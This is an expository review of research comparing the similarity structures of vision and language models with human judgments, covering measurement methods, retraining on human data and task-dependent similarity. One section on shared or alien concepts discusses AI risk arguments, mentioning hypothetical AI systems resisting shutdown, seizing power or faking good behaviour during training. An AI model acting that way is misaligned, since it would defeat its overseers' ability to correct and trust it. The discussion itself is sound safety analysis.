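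This correction weakened some of the well-known evidence that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models seem to be more alike in which items they place close together, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in how they arrange the items overall.

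### When answers and activations disagree

Linhardt and colleagues compared two ways of getting a language model's choice on 2,539 word triplets. They asked the model directly and checked which option's activations had the higher cosine similarity to the reference word's. For a version of Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, the activations matched the majority of people on 80% of triplets, while the answers matched on only 44%. Too few answers were in an invalid format to explain the gap. For the version with seven billion parameters, both methods scored 79%. The activation scores come from the best layer, which inflates them, but the small model still seems to encode similarities that its answers don't reflect.

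The measured similarity also depends on the task researchers give the model. Schiekiera and colleagues ran 17.5 million trials with eight language models and 5,000 nouns, and compared each model's answers with its own activations. In one task, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. In the other, it named five words that came to mind. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar answers. These similarities correlated with those in the activations at 0.43 for the forced choices and 0.18 for the free associations. Free associations are less informative partly because two nouns often share few answers.

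Measuring similarity from a model's answers is the natural choice for predicting what the model will say, and the only option when its activations aren't available. Measuring it from activations can reveal distinctions that the model doesn't yet use in its answers but could after further training.

### How a flexible fit can pick the wrong model

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the model that best predicts people's similarity judgments is the one most like them. They used 20 vision models and 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. For three images *a*, *b* and *c*, a model's probability of picking *a* is

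P(*a* is odd) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

Here S is the similarity of two images, and T sets how random the choices are. If S_bc = 2, S_ab = 1, S_ac = 0 and T = 1, the probability of picking *a* is 0.67.

The researchers fitted a linear map to each model's activations to improve its predictions of people's answers. With the most flexible maps, several models came close to the best accuracy possible given the variation in those answers, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

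They then ran simulations in which they knew which model had generated the choices. One of the fitted models generated artificial choices with as much randomness as people's. All 20 models then started again from their original activations, fitted new linear maps to the artificial choices and predicted choices about new images. The model that had generated the data should have made the most accurate predictions.

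With a few thousand choices for fitting, the model that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which is closer to a typical experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time. Picking a model at random would have been right 5% of the time. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values didn't help. Some models won repeatedly on data they hadn't generated, especially one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

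Fitting can hide the differences between models that the comparison is supposed to find. Models whose original arrangement changed most during fitting were harder to identify as the source of simulated data. Less flexible maps made the right model easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. The simulations were also easier than real research because the right model was always among the candidates, whereas no vision model is a copy of the human mind.

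A flexible fit is still useful for testing whether a model contains the information behind people's judgments, but it is a poor test of which similarities the model itself relies on, because the fit can supply the attention weights that the model lacks.

### Measuring similarity that changes with the task

Many studies average a word's activations over many sentences to get one stable representation. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each noun over 50 sentences, the correlation between activations and forced choices was 0.35, compared with 0.46 when the noun appeared in the task's own instructions. The best-matching layers also moved, from about 30% of the way through the model to about 72%.

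Averaging human judgments across instructions can remove task-relative similarity altogether. Suppose the model's map in the earlier example is also the map people produce when they judge by kind. Averaged over the size and kind instructions, the human distance between the orange and the baseball is 3, as is the distance between the orange and the pumpkin. A model that always weights size and kind equally would match the order of the averaged distances perfectly, and so would a model that switches between them exactly as people do.

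A better design uses the same items under several instructions and makes a separate matrix for each instruction. Studdiford and colleagues did this by asking language models to judge the similarity of the round objects by size, by kind, or with no respect stated. But high scores on the separate matrices don't show that a model switches between respects. In the example, the model that never switches has a rank correlation of 0.87 with each of the human matrices for size and kind.

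To detect switching, researchers need to compare each of the model's matrices with every human matrix, including those collected under other instructions. When told to judge by size, a model that switches as people do scores 1 against the human size matrix and 0.5 against the kind matrix. When told to judge by kind, it scores the reverse. The model that never switches scores 0.87 in all four comparisons, whether or not the instructions match. Repeating each instruction would show how much the matrices vary by chance.

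The activations also have to come from a point where the instruction can affect them. Most language models process text in order, so an instruction placed after the word "orange" can't change the activations for that word. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, asked a text-only model to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described. The request to see made the model's nearest neighbours match a vision model's more closely, but only in activations averaged over the text it generated. In activations from the prompt alone, the request reduced the match.

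### Testing a measure by its predictions

A model can match people's similarity judgments on every measure and still generalize differently. Two sorting machines could represent the four objects identically, but one could sort new objects by size and the other by kind, because their later stages use different parts of the representation. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the representations, so neither measure can detect a difference in how the two machines use them. The gradient products that describe a training step can detect it, because they also depend on how each activation affects the output.

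A stricter test of a similarity measure is whether it predicts generalization. Before training the model, researchers would choose the items, layer and measure, and record how similar each new case is to the training examples. After training, they would check whether the model's behaviour changed most on the cases rated most similar. The measure should also predict these changes better than simpler measures, such as how many words two inputs share. Avitan and Golan recommend testing on images unlike those used for fitting, or on images chosen because the candidate models disagree about them. If all the candidates make the same prediction, the result can't show which one is right.

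The human-like kernels in Wynn and colleagues' study of moral judgments passed a version of this test, but the learners in that study made predictions directly from the measured similarities. When researchers fine-tune a language model, the similarities they measure may not be the ones that determine how training on one example affects the model's behavior on another.

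## Whether models' default similarity structure is human-like

A model's default similarity structure is the one that researchers find when they don't tell the model in what respect to compare things.

### Language models

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 openly available models on 128 familiar things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two things was more similar to a third. They then turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map and used Procrustes R² to compare it with a map of human judgments, which came from 12,340 people who had picked the odd one out among three photographs.

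The models read words while the people saw photographs, but this difference may matter little. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged 100 photographs by similarity and separately arranged 100 captions describing them. The two average arrangements correlated at 0.78, but one person's arrangement of photographs and another's arrangement of captions correlated at only 0.16 on average. A "human-like" default therefore reflects an average over many people, which few individuals may match closely.

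The 77 models differed in many ways, so Studdiford and colleagues tested each factor alone and then in a regression that controlled for the others.

| Ingredient | Correlation with human-likeness | Coefficient with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | (tuned models scored higher) | 0.13 |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Width of the embedding | 0.54 | 0.048 |
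| Maximum length of input | 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | (no clear effect) | −0.10 |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | no clear effect |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | no clear effect |

*Instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of human-likeness. Attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, are unrelated to the attention weights in psychological models. Larger models were generally more human-like, but size did not clearly improve the prediction once the regression included layer width. The result for images is uncertain because few of the models had trained on them.

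Instruction tuning could raise the score by changing which things the model treats as alike, or just by making the model better at answering the question. A model that often doesn't answer the question will produce a noisy similarity map, even if its activations are human-like.

The study of 32 models by Linhardt and colleagues helps separate these because it compared activations with answers. Tuning raised the activations' agreement with the human majority from 66% to 80% in the smallest Qwen model, and from 59% to 78% in a Minitron model with four billion parameters. In the Llama models, which already agreed about 80% of the time, agreement rose by only one or two points. So tuning changed the similarity structure of some models, and others had little room to improve.

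Larger models agreed more with people in their answers, but not in their activations. The pretrained model whose activations agreed best with people had only 450 million parameters, yet its tuned version never gave an answer in the requested format. Among the tuned Llama models, agreement in answers rose from 48% at one billion parameters to 69% at three billion and 82% at eight billion, while agreement in activations stayed between 80% and 82%. Part of the link between size and human-likeness in the 77-model study may therefore reflect how well the models answer questions.

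The average person also agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so the best models did about as well as a typical person. But people who depart from the majority presumably do so on different questions, while models can all make the same mistake. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but the activations of every pretrained model favoured "rat". How clearly a model's activations favoured one option also correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much people agreed, so the activations were a poor guide to which questions divide people.

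"Rat" is an understandable answer because it is better than "meow" if the question is about kinds of thing, though "meow" is better if the question is about what goes with what. The models seem to represent the association that people used but give it less weight, much as the grocer and the packer weigh kind and size differently.

Two further comparisons suggest that a model doesn't need to be especially capable to have a human-like default for common nouns. Studdiford and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, and some open models with much lower scores on standard benchmarks were more human-like than it was. An older method, fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, was also human-like to a notable degree, so much of the human pattern must already be present in how people use words. The match with human judgments was weaker for animals and foods than for furniture and containers,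 and weaker for words with several meanings.

### Vision models

In the best-known early mismatch between human and machine vision, image classifiers relied on texture where people rely more on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported this around 2018 for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier that relies on texture would label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". The training labels didn't rule out relying on texture, because cats in photographs nearly always have both the shape and the fur of a cat.

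This is less accurate as a general description of machine vision now that some models also learn from language. Simkova and colleagues compared two sets of networks that had the same design, training images and random starting values, and differed only in their training target. One set learned to predict category labels, and the other learned to predict a language model's embedding of a caption. From the fourth layer onward, the networks trained on captions matched human similarity judgments better. Captions describe how the things in a scene relate to one another, whereas training on category labels treats every wrong answer as equally wrong.

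*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also use the same dimensions as people. The researchers used photographs of 360 rocks, which few people have names for. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, rated the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers turned the ratings into eight-dimensional maps, then rotated and stretched each map to fit a human one.

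GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red against green. A Qwen model reached 0.75 for red against green. ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, also had several of the human dimensions, with correlations of 0.69 for lightness and 0.76 for grain size, but it had almost no correlation for red against green (0.01). The fit could stretch each dimension separately, so it didn't test whether the models weight the dimensions as people do.

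In a second test, the researchers used the maps without such stretching. They put each map into Nosofsky's exemplar model, with equal weights on all eight dimensions, and predicted how people in another experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories.

| Source of the map | Variance in people's choices explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86% |
| Human similarity ratings | 84% |
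| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% |

The model's ratings predicted people better than people's own ratings did, probably because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which left the human data noisy. When the researchers added five more rated dimensions and let the attention weights vary, the gap between GPT-4o and the human map shrank to less than a point, and ResNet-50 rose to 84%. Much of ResNet-50's earlier shortfall therefore came from wrong weighting and a few missing dimensions.

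Agreement at this level needn't extend to the early stages of vision. *MAME*, a study of images that differ physically but look alike to people, found that networks matched people well in high-level features but less well in low-level processing.

### Retraining vision models on human judgments

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision models agree with people about how things are related, both within a category and across very different ones. They had 473 people pick the odd one out among three photographs. Each set showed three things from one category (such as three dogs), two from one category and one from another, or three from different categories. They then compared the majority choice with the choices implied by the activations of several vision models.

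| Photographs | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |
| Three from different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |

An ordinary classifier scored 36% on photographs from three different categories, where guessing would score 33%, so it reflected almost none of the human judgement that a dog and a fish belong together more than either does with a chair. That model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs shared textures, colours or backgrounds. The models did best at telling one category from another, which is what classifiers are trained to do. Muttenthaler and colleagues stress the failure on broad relations, but most of the models also scored well below people on fine distinctions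 within a category.

The first of three steps in retraining the models was to make a *teacher*, a model that imitates human judgments. The researchers started with SigLIP, which had learned to match images with text, and fitted a linear map to its activations using the odd-one-out data that supplied the human map in the 77-model study. They fitted the map to estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, so that the teacher would also learn which questions are hard. Its accuracy on the human data rose from 44% to 62%; the highest achievable score is about 67%.

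The researchers then used the teacher to label new data. They sorted more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's activations, and drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher estimated the probability that each pair was the most similar. The researchers thus used judgments about 1,854 photographs to produce training data covering more than a million.

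Finally, other models, the *students*, trained to give the same probabilities as the teacher. For each set, the training error is

error = Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives 0.6 to orange and pumpkin, 0.3 to orange and baseball and 0.1 to baseball and pumpkin, while a student gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The error is 0.6 · log 2 − 0.3 · log 2, or about 0.21, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. A penalty for moving far from the original parameters helped the students to keep what they already knew.

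After this training, the students represented lizards as more similar to other animals and less similar to plants. On photographs from three different categories, every student matched the majority more often than a typical person did. The students also tended to be less certain about questions that people answered slowly. On the same comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, and clearly worse than the students.

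The retrained models were also better at other tasks. Given one labelled example of each class, they classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. They improved on tests where the new images come from different subgroups of a class than the training images, such as different breeds of dog. On natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

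These gains are the most direct evidence that a more human-like similarity structure helps a vision model generalize, since the researchers changed the structure and then measured the result. But the students learned from a strong model as well as from people, and we can't tell from the gains alone how much came from each. The method also doesn't teach a model to change its comparisons with context, because the teacher gives each pair of images one fixed similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this neglect of context first among the work's limitations.

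### A U-shaped relationship

Earlier work had found that models with a poor match to human similarity sometimes did very well on other tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, offered an explanation. They imagine a teacher who tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions of the form "is it closer to *a* than to *b*?". If the two have different similarity structures, some answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. When a share *ε* of the answers is wrong, each one carries

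*C* = 1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/*C*. With a tenth of the answers wrong, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as a perfectly aligned student would. With three tenths wrong it needs about 8.4 times as many, and with half wrong no number is enough. Beyond that point the need falls again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are wrong can reverse them all. Learning should therefore be best at either extreme of alignment and worst in the middle.

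Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 vision models' representations align with those of humans, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most aligned models learned best from a few examples, and the least aligned did better than those near the average. Robustness followed a similar pattern. When alignment was measured by correlation, the five most aligned models averaged 62% accuracy on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, compared with 39% for five with average alignment and 51% for the five least aligned. They concluded that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data but not necessary.

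The high end of the curve fits the later retraining results. The low end is harder to attribute to the theory. The theory predicts the worst point where model and person agree on half of the comparisons, but the statistical test put it at the average of the 491 models, and there is no reason for the two to coincide. For the theory to explain a badly aligned model's success, the model would have to disagree with people on most comparisons. A simpler explanation is that some models have a similarity structure that is unlike people's but still useful. The BEiT family, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

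The benefit also depends on the material. Alignment measured on photographs of everyday objects explained about a fifth of the variation in how well models learned from one example per class when the new task used similar photographs. It explained less for greyscale images of clothing, and even less for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human similarity to be the wrong guide in fields such as protein folding, where people's intuitions are poor.

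### Human-like structure without human judgments

People acquire their similarity structure without training on someone else's odd-one-out choices. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, suggest that it comes from having to learn new tasks quickly. A painter may care about an apple's colour, and a hungry person about the fact that it is food. A learner who can't know which property will matter next needs a representation that makes either easy to pick out.

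They tested this with *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small tasks to make it better at learning new ones. Each of their thousands of tasks had a hidden rule, such as "fabric items" or "small animals", which the model had to work out from a series of images, with feedback after each one. An existing vision model, which stayed fixed, turned each image into activations, and a linear map adjusted during training transformed these before passing them to the model being trained. Afterwards the researchers kept only the linear map and compared the activations before and after it.

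For all four vision models tested, the mapped activations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original activations did. They were usually also better at predicting how people learn a new category from feedback. A linear map can't add information, so the original activations must already have contained the information people use, and training the map changed how much each part counted.

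Two controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same tasks without having to infer the rule from feedback was less human-like in most comparisons. Tasks based on textures and parts of objects, instead of whole concepts, also gave weaker results. But the claim that the training used no human data needs qualifying, because the researchers took their rules from the activations of CLIP, a model that had learned from images with human-written text. Rules such as "fabric items" are human concepts, so the experiment shows that quick learning over human concepts produces human-like similarity. It leaves open whether quick learning over other concepts would do so.

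### Shared or alien concepts

These studies bear on an older dispute about whether capable AI systems will use concepts that people can recognize. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the structure of the world leads very different learners to much the same concepts. John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) treats this as the main point on which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, disagree. If the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the terms a strong AI uses. If it fails badly, an instruction such as "keep people safe" has no faithful translation, and Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would then be reasonable. He gives the pessimistic view a probability of about 10–20%.

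Under the related *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks' representations should converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance weakened part of the evidence. They proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" version, in which networks come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

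That correction is also disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that convergence in the overall arrangement remains an open question.

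Even full convergence between models wouldn't show why they converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.86 versus 0.61). Some of the agreement between models must therefore come from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further inference that, because models converge, there is a single reality they converge on.

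Models can also agree with one another but not with people. The vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested did not agree very well with each other or with people. Before retraining, models with different training objectives had quite different similarity structures, which became alike only after the models learned from human judgments. The world's structure had therefore not been enough to make those models represent broad relations among everyday things in similar ways.

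In language models, the influence of the world is hard to separate from the influence of human data, because all their text comes from people. Instruction tuning is a strong predictor and fastText performs well, which both suggest the influence of human data. The best evidence for the influence of the world comes from vision models. Before retraining, DINOv2 agreed most with people about broad relations, while the classifier trained on human labels was close to chance. DINOv2 had learned from photographs that people took and selected, but without any labels or captions.

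Yudkowsky described the thinking of AI systems, including GPT-3, as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". This fits poorly with the studies of language models if it is meant to cover everyday concepts, since even small models arrange common nouns much as people do. His reply to Wentworth's post makes a narrower claim. He expects AI systems to share human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to action, and least on those whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He puts human values in this last group.

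One response in the same discussion is that an AI has to predict people too, and that a good model of people will include what they value. This is plausible, but it would give the AI a concept of human values without giving it those values. Yudkowsky and Wentworth agree on this point. Neither expects present training methods to reliably aim a system at a chosen concept, even one the system already has, and Yudkowsky suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether they can.

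Hardly any of the measurements cover the concepts that Yudkowsky worries about most. They mostly cover things like lions, banjos and rocks, where he expects models and humans to agree. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words, and instruction tuning again predicted which models were more human-like, but this doesn't show how close any model came to human judgments. Wynn and colleagues found a poor match for moral comparisons, but they tested older models, so their result is only weak evidence of a larger gap. A better test would use the same method and the same models for both everyday objects and moral or self-referring concepts.

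In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether safety requires human-like concepts. He accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI needs motives for rejecting certain actions, and those motives can rest on strange concepts as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

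Carlsmith also doubts that the concepts will be so strange. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at it. But language models learn what people mean by honesty and harmlessness early in training, before developers try to instil either. Pretrained models' default similarity structure is human-like, which gives the general point some support, though the tests used simpler words.

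He concedes that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other motives fail to rule out, or might fake good behaviour in training. He also grants that unfamiliar concepts make it harder for people to predict how a motive will apply in a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes that any period of doing so would be short. If he is right, a mismatch between a system's similarity structure and people's removes the usual grounds for expecting a rule learned from examples to carry over as its teachers intended, but doesn't by itself make the system unsafe.

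## Whether models change similarity with the task as people do

A model can share people's default sense of similarity but fail to adjust it to the task as the grocer and the packer do. Studdiford and colleagues tested whether three open language models make this adjustment, using the 46 round objects. They asked each model which of two objects was more similar to a third, as Giallanza and colleagues had asked people. Two were Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the other was a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion. One prompt told the model to judge by size, another by kind, and a neutral one did not say what to judge by.

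The researchers turned the answers to each prompt into a two-dimensional map and used Procrustes analysis to compare it with the human maps for size and kind.

| Prompt | Human map | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Kind | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Judge by kind | Kind | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Neutral | Size | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Judge by size | Size | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

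With the neutral prompt, all three models leaned toward kind. Their maps were closer to the human map for kind, and their answers were more often correct by kind than by size, so telling them to judge by kind could change little. The size prompt is a harder test, and only the largest model's map moved closer to the human size map. The smaller Gemma's map stayed about as close as before, and Qwen's moved away. With so few objects, some of these differences may be noise, but there is little evidence that the instruction reliably makes a model arrange things by size as people do. Showing the models worked examples of size judgments didn't help either, and their maps' correlations with the human size map were between 0.14 and 0.44.

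### Editing activations instead of prompting

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour by editing its activations, which is called *steering*. Studdiford and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, all with no instruction in the prompt:

- For a *task vector*, they gave the model 14 questions already answered by size, followed by one without an answer. They recorded the activations at the end of this prompt and put them in place of the activations for a new question.
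- For a *difference in means*, they subtracted the activations that followed examples answered by kind from those that followed examples answered by size, and added the result to the activations for a new question.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found the feature that was most active when the prompt was about size and added a large multiple of it. They did this only for the smaller Gemma.

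They used the same methods to steer the models toward kind. Prompting produced more correct answers than any of the edits, for both size and kind. It also produced more human-like maps for kind, where the edits' maps correlated with the human one at only 0.26 to 0.66. For size, the prompt's maps were not clearly more human-like. In the smaller Gemma, the sparse autoencoder's map correlated with the human one at 0.56, about the same as the prompt's.

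### Correct answers from an unlike arrangement

Some of the methods made the models about as accurate as people, but the models' maps still differed from people's. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which of two distances is shorter, while the map depends on all the distances together.

In the earlier invented map for people who judge by size, the orange is at (−2, 1), the baseball at (−2, −1), the pumpkin at (2, 1) and the bowling ball at (2, −1). The first coordinate is size, and the second is kind, which people don't manage to ignore completely. A model that uses size alone would place the orange and the baseball together at (−2, 0) and the other two at (2, 0). It would get every clear question about size right, but its map would explain only 80% of the variance in the human one. If its second coordinate instead reflected some unrelated property that the orange shares with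 the bowling ball, it would still answer those questions correctly, but the figure would fall to 64%.

The best correlation any model achieved with the size prompt was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance. The invented coordinates can't be compared closely with real ones, but ignoring kind is probably not the whole explanation. A model may also get different questions wrong than people do. When two objects are close in size, people may lean toward the one of the same kind, while a model may choose for some other reason.

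Whether this matters depends on what the model is used for. For packing boxes, a model that completely ignores an object's kind would be better than one that imitates people. But someone who expects a model to decide close cases as a person would can be wrong, even if the model got every easy case right.

*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found the same gap with figurative language. Models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences agreed much less. Agreement generally improved when the instructions asked for a number and a short justification, so part of the mismatch came from the instructions.

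### Stronger models

The models in the round-objects study are much smaller than the best models of late 2026. Studdiford and colleagues saw no drastic change between 9 and 27 billion parameters, but they caution that larger models could behave differently. The weak results for size therefore don't establish a limit on current systems.

The evidence about strong models is better for images. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million human judgments on 24,342 sets of three images. People picked the odd one out in each set several times, each time for a different named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. Five people judged each combination of images and aspect, and the researchers dropped a combination if three or more of them couldn't tell which image was the odd one out. Even the strongest vision-language models they tested,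 including commercial ones, often chose a different image than people did for the same aspect.

Wang and colleagues made these images hard to compare by generating them with fine differences on several aspects at once, because current models already handle coarse differences well. The disagreement between models and people is therefore larger than it would be for ordinary photographs. It still shows that in mid-2026, telling a strong model which aspect to consider was not enough to make it compare images as people do. A model they fine-tuned on their data came considerably closer to people and also did better than the other models on images from 17 unfamiliar programs.

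*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests a related ability, using choices between products. The study draws on a theory that people first classify a purchase as being for pleasure or for function, and then change how much weight they give each feature. The models did not reweight features as people do. They did seem to classify the purchase, because their choices shifted when the question came after eight example problems about pleasure or function. A model can thus respond to a change of context in roughly the right direction without making the same adjustment as a person.

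### Where the change happens

In *Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an early comparison of models' answers with embeddings, Giallanza and Campbell (2024) found that leading models, like people, reasoned differently about the same item when the surrounding items or the task changed. Embeddings from text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers, did not change as much. A researcher studying context effects with those embeddings could miss changes that are plain in a chat model's answers.

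This result is now partly historical, since researchers have tried to make embeddings depend on a stated condition. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) describes one method, which puts the condition and the text in a prompt and compares the resulting activations. Progress is hard to judge because the test data are flawed. In the standard dataset, people rate the similarity of the same two sentences under two different conditions. In *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) describe models' performance on this task as still subpar, but they also had to use language models to correct many of the conditions and human ratings.

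Activations inside a model can change with the task if the instruction comes early enough to affect them. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put an instruction before an image of two or three coloured shapes. They then measured how strongly the model represented each colour and shape. For red, they subtracted the model's average activations for all objects from its average for red objects, and measured how far each object's activations lay along the resulting direction.

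Telling the model to focus on shape moved each object further along the direction for its own shape and hardly changed its position for colour. Telling it to focus on colour did the reverse. This resembles a change in attention weights, and it affects the model's answers, because the model became less confident when the researchers removed the change. This part of the work tested only two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on simple images, but the results are evidence against the idea that these models keep one fixed representation of an image and only read it differently for each question.

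### Changes that people don't make

If a system's similarity judgments change with the task, they should still stay steady when only the method of asking changes. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh and colleagues compared three ways of measuring similarity among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People listed the features of each thing, chose the more similar of two options, or rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments from people in the United States. GPT-3, a leading model when the study began, did the same tasks. For each pair of similarity maps compared, the table shows how much of the variation in one was explained by the other.

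| Methods compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a common conceptual core behind all three tasks, while language models may have none because they represent every word in terms of the text around it. But GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a rating scale, which would explain the results at least as well. Its feature lists and choices agreed with each other as much as people's choices and ratings did. Its ratings agreed less with either, and they were also the least human-like, explaining 51% of the variation in human ratings. Having some models reason step by step made them more human-like, but only some became more consistent across tasks.

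People change their judgments in ways that seem unhelpful, such as rating North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024), Uprety, Liu and colleagues repeated that experiment with eight models, including GPT-4, on all 21 pairs of countries. They varied the wording of the question and the randomness of the models' answers, which gave 96 settings. They counted a setting as human-like if ratings were significantly higher with the less prominent country first and this difference disappeared when both orders appeared in one prompt.

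They count only nine qualifying settings and list eight. The test for the first condition has a 5% false-positive rate, so about five of the 96 settings would pass it by chance. Three of the eight also used the wording "how similar are A and B", which isn't a question about how one country compares with the other, so Tversky's explanation applies less clearly to them. The results are therefore weak evidence that these models share the human asymmetry.

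For many uses, ignoring the order of a comparison does no harm. Uprety and colleagues point out that a shopping assistant should give the same answer whether a customer asks if phone A is like phone B or if phone B is like phone A. An assistant needs to follow changes in people's purposes, but it can do that while ignoring the order in which they mention things.

### Extending new properties

Property induction tests generalization more directly, because it measures which other things a model extends a new property to. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (2022), Misra, Rayz and Ettinger found that language models were more likely to extend new properties to members of the same category. This fits the later finding that models tend to base similarity on kind.

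Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its choices often depended on which argument came first. GPT-4 was much closer to people and, like them, preferred arguments from similar things and from typical members of a category. It differed most clearly on arguments like the one about flies, orangutans and bees. When an extra example from a distant category was added to an argument about one kind of thing, people usually judged the conclusion less convincing. GPT-4 judged it more convincing, often explaining that more examples make a stronger case.

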